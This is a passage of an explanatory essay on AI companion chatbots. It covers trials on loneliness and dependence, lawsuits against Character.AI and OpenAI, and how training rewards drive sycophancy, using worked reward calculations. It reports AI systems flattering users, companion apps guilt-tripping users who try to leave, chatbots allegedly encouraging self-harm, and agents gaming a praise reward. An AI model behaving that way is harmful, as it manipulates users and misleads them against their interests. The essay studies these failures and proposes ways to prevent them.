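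The trial may also underestimate the risk. Llama-3.1-70B was already well behind the leading models in 2025, and a more capable chatbot might be better company. Real users can talk for hours, and those who seek out a companion app may be lonelier than the average adult. As with social media, an average effect near zero could hide serious harm to a few people.

The trials are therefore good evidence that relationship-seeking can create some attachment without improving health, but weak evidence about dependence. A better test of wanting would keep the chatbot available after payments ended, ask people how much they planned to use it, and record how often they exceeded their own limits.

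### Other trials, including some that found benefits

In another four-week trial, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text or with one of two voices, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal ones or anything they liked. In the version published in October 2025, none of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes, but the researchers did not control how much people used it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use rather than the reverse.

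*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. This companion may not have been very compelling, but the result is a good reason not to assume that every companion is unusually addictive.

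Some studies have found benefits. *CoMPASS* (2026) cites research in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did. In a trial published in March 2025, Michael Heinz and colleagues studied 210 adults who had depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Half used Therabot, a chatbot trained on therapeutic conversations written by experts, for four weeks, while the others waited for access. Symptoms improved more in the Therabot group. Comparing treatment with waiting can exaggerate the benefit, because the waiting group gets no attention. Still, the result suggests that a chatbot can help people with a specific problem when it is trained on what therapists think will help instead of what users enjoy.

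Evidence over longer periods is less encouraging, but also less reliable. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app on which people talk to AI characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because these users had less contact with other people, which fits the idea of displacement. But the study did not assign people to use the app, so a person whose friendships were already failing might both use it more and become unhappier. The 63% who did not return may also have differed from the rest, although the analysis included a statistical correction for this.

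### Compulsive use outside the trials

Researchers have documented strong attachment to chatbots more often than compulsive use. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues, who concluded that the 12 studies they reviewed did not establish either true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. They define attachment as wanting to stay close to someone, turning to them in distress, relying on them as a secure base and feeling distress at separation. They treat problematic use separately, using criteria close to those for compulsive use.

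*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research that followed users of Replika, a companion app, over time. Many saw the chatbot as a source of friendship, but some became strongly dependent and found it hard to disengage. The paper also cites a study that identified "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely than other users but scored higher on problematic use. If an AI were rewarded for reducing loneliness, these users would count as successes despite their dependence.

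Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that other users grieve when a company changes their companion's personality. Such grief can be intense. It shows that people valued the companion, but it doesn't show that they had tried and failed to stop using it.

Some companies also make it harder to end a conversation. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit of six companion apps, five of which responded to users' goodbyes with emotional manipulation, such as making them feel guilty for leaving. These tactics significantly increased engagement. Engagement after a goodbye is more direct evidence of a risk of compulsive use than a long conversation is, because the user has just said they want to leave.

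Estimates of how many people are affected are rough. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. The estimate came from software that looked for signs in conversations and could not measure how many of these users wanted to stop.

### The lawsuits

The best-known case concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology. She alleged that he had become dependent on the app, that his sleep and schoolwork had suffered, and that he kept finding ways to use it after his parents took away his phone. If this is accurate, his use was compulsive by a strict definition. In May 2025, a federal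 judge allowed most of her claims to proceed. In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle her case and several other families' cases, so no jury weighed the evidence.

Many lawsuits against OpenAI focus on what ChatGPT told people in crisis. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes a mother's suit alleging that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. According to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law, a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

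These are serious allegations, but most would not show compulsive use even if a court accepted them. A chatbot could encourage a suicidal person in a single conversation, without any compulsive use. Someone could also use a chatbot compulsively for years and never receive dangerous advice. But compulsive use and dangerous advice can reinforce each other, since a person who has withdrawn from friends and family has fewer people to contradict what the chatbot tells them.

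In June, Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reported that more than 20 suits were pending against OpenAI. The article also reported that courts had rejected attempts to defend chatbots under Section 230, the US law on liability for other people's posts. That month, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI. It alleges that ChatGPT is unsafe and contributed to mass shootings and users' suicides, and it wants to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. The case was still undecided in September, when Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, described it as a likely model for other plaintiffs whether Florida wins or loses. None of the chatbot cases has yet led to a verdict like the one against Meta and YouTube.

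Character.AI's legal problems have continued since its settlements. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. A court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) attributes the bankruptcy to high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". On 14 October, a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to address outstanding safety and privacy issues. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that they alleged the company had marketed the app as harmless entertainment while knowing that its chatbots posed serious risks.

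On 2 December, Character.AI announced that an investment vehicle called Smirks and Pangs had won the auction for the app with a bid worth more than $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Private lawsuits and investigations by US states and foreign regulators continue (The News International, *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business...*, 2026). A judge still has to approve the sale at a hearing on 7 and 8 December (Faisal, *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, 2026). Character.AI wants to sell its assets free of existing claims as far as the law allows (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). If the judge agrees, people with claims against the company may have to seek compensation from what remains of it, while the new owner keeps the app running.

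## When useful feedback is unpleasant

The relationship-seeking chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' trial were also more sycophantic, meaning they were more likely to agree with users or praise them when the facts did not justify it. Rewarding any system for how its users feel can encourage this, because useful feedback is often unpleasant. Experiments show that people tend to prefer flattering advice, and that they can learn more from a class that feels less useful. But harsh criticism can also do harm, so rewarding a chatbot for disagreeing with people would not solve the problem.

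### A physics class that felt worse

*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of teaching 149 students in introductory physics courses at Harvard. The researchers randomly divided each course into two groups for two classes. In the first, on balanced forces, one group heard a polished lecture, in which the instructor solved problems while the students filled in the answers on a handout. The other group tried to solve the same problems together before their instructor gave them the same solutions. In the next class, on fluids, the groups swapped methods.

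After each class, students rated how much they felt they had learned, then took a 12-question test. They scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active classes, enough to move a typical student from the 50th to about the 68th percentile. But they rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower.

Each group experienced both methods with identical materials, so differences between the students are unlikely to explain the result. The person who wrote the tests also had not seen the slides. This is convincing evidence that the students' feelings misled them, although the tests came straight after class and did not measure how much they remembered later.

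Deslauriers and colleagues think the students wrongly judged their learning by how smooth the class felt and how little they struggled. Of the 17 students they interviewed, 15 found the active classes disjointed. Students who already knew more physics were better at judging how much they had learned, so the feeling of learning seems least reliable for beginners.

Suppose an AI tutor can either explain a problem or let the student try it first, with the same effects as in this experiment. A tutor rewarded only for the feeling of learning would explain everything. It might also choose easy problems and pass over mistakes, since these would make learning feel smoother too. If test scores were added to the reward and counted equally, the tutor would still explain everything, because explaining raises the feeling of learning by 0.56 and lowers test scores by only 0.46. Test scores would have to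 count more than 0.56/0.46 ≈ 1.2 times as much for the tutor to let students try first.

Human teachers face similar pressure. Deslauriers and colleagues cite research finding that a third of instructors who tried active teaching returned to lectures, many because students complained.

Active teaching does not always feel worse, however. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment with 146 medical students. The students scored 0.27 standard deviations higher after active sessions than after passive ones, and their feeling of learning was 0.56 standard deviations higher. They discussed each multiple-choice question for only a minute or two before hearing the answer, and had worked in teams the year before, so they may have struggled less. A tutor rewarded for students' feelings would have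 learned the better method here, but its designers could not have known that without testing the students.

The timing of a rating also matters, and one given at the end of a course is probably a better reward than one given at the end of a class. In an article from Harvard (2019), Deslauriers said that overall course evaluations rose in every course his team had converted to active learning. In one course, the instructor began with a 20-minute talk about why effort can feel like failure, and by the end of term over 65% of students felt more positive about the effectiveness of active learning. The talk may have influenced what they reported as well as what they noticed.

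### OpenAI's flattering update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. The company trains its chatbots on a combination of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

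A simple calculation shows how an extra signal can do this. Suppose a user asks about a business plan with a serious flaw, and

total reward = (1 − w) × main reward + w × user approval

where w is the weight on approval. The scores are invented:

| Reply | Main reward | User approval | Total at w = 0.2 | Total at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the flaw | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Calls the plan brilliant | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

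The chatbot learns to flatter once the weight w exceeds one third, although the main reward is still higher for the frank reply. A smaller weight might have been harmless and even useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

OpenAI's automated tests mostly looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But the user trial relied on thumbs ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, so it measured much the same thing as the new reward and was unlikely to reveal the reward's flaw. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and trusted the users' reactions.

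Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add such tests, give more weight to testers' impressions, and block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even if users liked it. The last commitment is probably the most important, because it means other evidence can outweigh users' approval.

Making a chatbot less sycophantic may also make it less popular. *When AI Gives Advice*, published in December 2025, asked experts to compare advice from chatbots and from Reddit users. GPT-4o beat its successor, GPT-5, on every measure except sycophancy. The models differ in many other ways, so reduced sycophancy may not have caused GPT-5's lower ratings. But a company that judged its models only by such ratings would have had a reason to keep GPT-4o.

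### Advice about quarrels

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026) provides the most direct evidence of how sycophancy affects people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues first tested 11 models on requests for advice and descriptions of people's behaviour. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. These models date from the GPT-4o era, so the figures may not describe the leading models of late 2026.

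The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being in a quarrel in which Reddit users had judged them to be at fault, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot, which the researchers had randomly set to be sycophantic or not. The table shows the effect of sycophancy in one of the imagined-quarrel experiments and in the live one, in points on scales from 1 to 7:

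| Rating | Imagined quarrel | Real quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the AI's integrity | +0.61 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to use it again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

People preferred the advice that made them less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 50% of those who had received a sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Neither a warmer or colder tone nor telling people that the advice came from a human clearly changed their judgements. Many described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair", so they may not have realised that they needed a second opinion.

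The experiments have no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference could therefore come from the critical chatbot persuading people they were wrong, rather than the sycophantic one persuading them they were right. Nobody knew who was at fault in the real quarrels, and Cheng and colleagues deliberately asked about ambiguous ones, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

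The word "dependence" in the title also needs care. Willingness to use a chatbot again after one conversation is evidence of a preference, which is far from compulsive use. The researchers measured what people intended to do and did not follow them to see whether their relationships suffered.

### Following advice without feeling better

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial of what happened after people received AI advice. The researchers recruited 2,302 people in the UK to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen comparison group discussed hobbies.

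Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. More than 60% of people followed the advice even on high-stakes decisions. But the well-being of those who had discussed a problem was slightly worse than the hobby group's immediately after the conversation, and no better weeks later.

The advice may still have been useful despite this result. Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, and the hobby group received advice too, so there was no comparison with people who had no conversation. Advice might also help someone prepare for an interview without changing a broad measure of mood, anxiety and life satisfaction. The early dip in well-being could reflect that problems are less pleasant to talk about than hobbies. A system rewarded for people's mood straight after the conversation would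 have learned to steer them away from discussing their problems.

Luettgau and colleagues found no clear link between sycophancy overall and whether people followed the advice. In an exploratory analysis of sycophancy's separate components, people followed advice more often after conversations with more flattery, but the researchers did not control how much the chatbot flattered anyone. In a separate experiment, cited in *Tailored to you* (2026), people rarely adopted moral advice that the AI had justified badly.

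### Criticism can also harm

Even if people like flattery too much, research on feedback between people suggests that rewarding a chatbot for criticism instead would be a mistake. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, a 1996 meta-analysis by Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi, combined 607 comparisons between people who had received feedback on a task and people who had not. Feedback improved performance by an average of 0.41 standard deviations, but made it worse in more than a third of the comparisons.

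Kluger and DeNisi (1998) explain in *Feedback Interventions* that information about failure was, on average, as helpful as information about success. Where the feedback directed people's attention mattered more. Feedback helped less when it contained praise or destructive criticism, probably because both made people think about themselves instead of the task. For example, a student can learn what to fix from "the third step uses the wrong formula" but not from "you are careless" or "you are brilliant".

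They also found that feedback helped more on simple or familiar tasks, so the people who most needed it often benefited least. Feedback worked better when combined with goals set beforehand. These findings are about task performance and are a weaker guide to advice about a marriage, but they suggest that a chatbot should be specific and refer to the user's goals.

Rewarding disagreement would also produce false accusations. Suppose 60 of 100 people who describe a quarrel to a chatbot are at fault. A chatbot that always blames the user would wrongly accuse the other 40, though it would misjudge fewer people than one that always takes the user's side. Rewarding accurate judgements would be better, but someone would have to know who was at fault, and the chatbot usually hears only one side.

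### Who decides what is good for people?

A physics student wants to learn physics, so a tutor that makes the student struggle serves the student's own goal. It is harder to justify correcting someone who asks whether to leave a secure job for the theatre. A chatbot trained to maximize average life satisfaction might talk most people out of it, including some who would have knowingly accepted the risk. Critics would call this paternalistic, because the chatbot or its maker would be deciding what a good life is.

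To address the objection that their optional well-being mode is paternalistic, Anderson and colleagues would let users choose the mode and overrule it. They also want the chatbot to give a short reason whenever it disagrees, tied to the user's stated goals or to evidence. They concede that some paternalism remains, since a company can still steer people through default settings and the names it gives each mode.

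Anderson and colleagues also point out that the standard alternative, a chatbot rewarded for approval or engagement, affects people's lives too, usually without anyone checking how. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks companies can avoid the question by giving users whatever they like. It is less persuasive as a defence of a system that overrides people's considered choices, which Anderson and colleagues do not propose.

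### Rewarding what happens later

A delayed reward could change which advice a chatbot learns to give. Anderson and colleagues describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. A reply such as "They're probably just busy" is comforting and may be true, but weeks of such replies can keep the user from facing the situation honestly.

Suppose the chatbot could instead ask what the user would need to see before giving up hope, and suggest asking the other person directly. The user rates each reply from 0 to 1 straight away, then says a month later how much the conversation helped. Reassurance scores 0.9 at first and 0.3 later, while the harder question scores 0.5 and 0.8. If w is now the weight on the later rating, then

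reward for reassurance = 0.9(1 − w) + 0.3w = 0.9 − 0.6w

reward for the question = 0.5(1 − w) + 0.8w = 0.5 + 0.3w

| Weight on the later rating | Reassurance | Harder question | Reply that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | Reassurance |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.58 | Reassurance |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.65 | Harder question |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.80 | Harder question |

The preferred reply changes when w exceeds 0.44, so a small delayed reward might not change a chatbot's behaviour, even if it made the training look more responsible.

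Because later ratings are expensive to collect, Anderson and colleagues also discuss cheaper substitutes. Developers could score each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as whether it invites the user to consider another person's view, though they would first have to check that these features lead to better outcomes. They could also train a model to forecast the later rating from an unfinished conversation. In the simplest version, each reply would then earn an extra reward:

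extra reward = forecast after the reply − forecast before it

If the forecast starts at 0.40, the extra reward is −0.05 for reassurance that lowers it to 0.35 and +0.20 for the harder question that raises it to 0.60. The chatbot gets this information immediately instead of a month later. It also gains nothing by repeatedly raising and lowering the forecast, because the changes cancel out, which avoids the problem of the agents that went in circles to collect praise. But a forecast can only help a chatbot pursue the goal its designers chose, and if the forecast is wrong, the chatbot may learn to exploit its errors.

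Anderson and colleagues suggest regret as one outcome, but a chatbot rewarded for low regret could learn to be more sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic advice made people more certain they were right, so someone who never apologised to a friend might regret it less. The chatbot might also discourage people from taking any risk they could later regret. Progress toward a goal the user set in advance is harder to fake, especially if someone else can verify it, but rewarding it would also reward the chatbot for suggesting easy goals.

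These weaknesses are another reason to use long-term measures for testing before using them for training, as Anderson and colleagues recommend. Even the tests could mislead, because a chatbot's average rating will rise if the people it hurt most stop answering its surveys.

### Choosing a coach and limiting the discomfort

Letting users choose a coach that challenges them would not require predicting their future. The choice is similar to one in Allcott and colleagues' experiment, where people set limits on their own social media use.

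The choice is useful only if the coach behaves differently. In the experiment on training chatbots with users who seek validation, the chatbot became more lenient even toward people who had asked it to tell them if they were wrong. Anderson and colleagues argue that a new button or instruction is not enough if training still rewards approval. The choice also does little for people who do not realise the chatbot is flattering them. Anderson and colleagues therefore suggest that the chatbot watch for patterns such as repeated requests for reassurance, point them out, and ask whether the user wants a different mode.

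Another design would keep the user's mood in the calculation but only as a limit. The chatbot would maximize some measure of benefit, as long as a reply did not make the user feel too much worse. Suppose a student asks for comments on an essay, and the possible replies have these effects:

| Reply | Change in mood | Improvement in the next draft |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the essay brilliant | +3 | 0 |
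| Explains the main flaw and how to fix it | −1 | 5 |
| Lists 40 faults in a scornful tone | −6 | 6 |

A chatbot would choose the flattery if it maximized the student's mood and the scorn if it maximized improvement. If it maximized improvement without letting mood fall by more than 2 points, it would explain the main flaw. It would also get no reward for making the student feel better than that limit requires.

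Unlike the powered wheelchair's limits on exertion, a general limit on disappointment would be very hard to set. Someone who describes stroke symptoms needs to be told to call an ambulance, however frightening that is. The limit would also have to apply to changes in mood rather than its level, since a grieving person may already be below any fixed minimum. And because the limit depends on the same uncertain measurements of mood as any other reward, a chatbot might satisfy it by adding so much reassurance to bad news that the user misses the point. Testers could check for this by asking users to explain the bad news in their own words.
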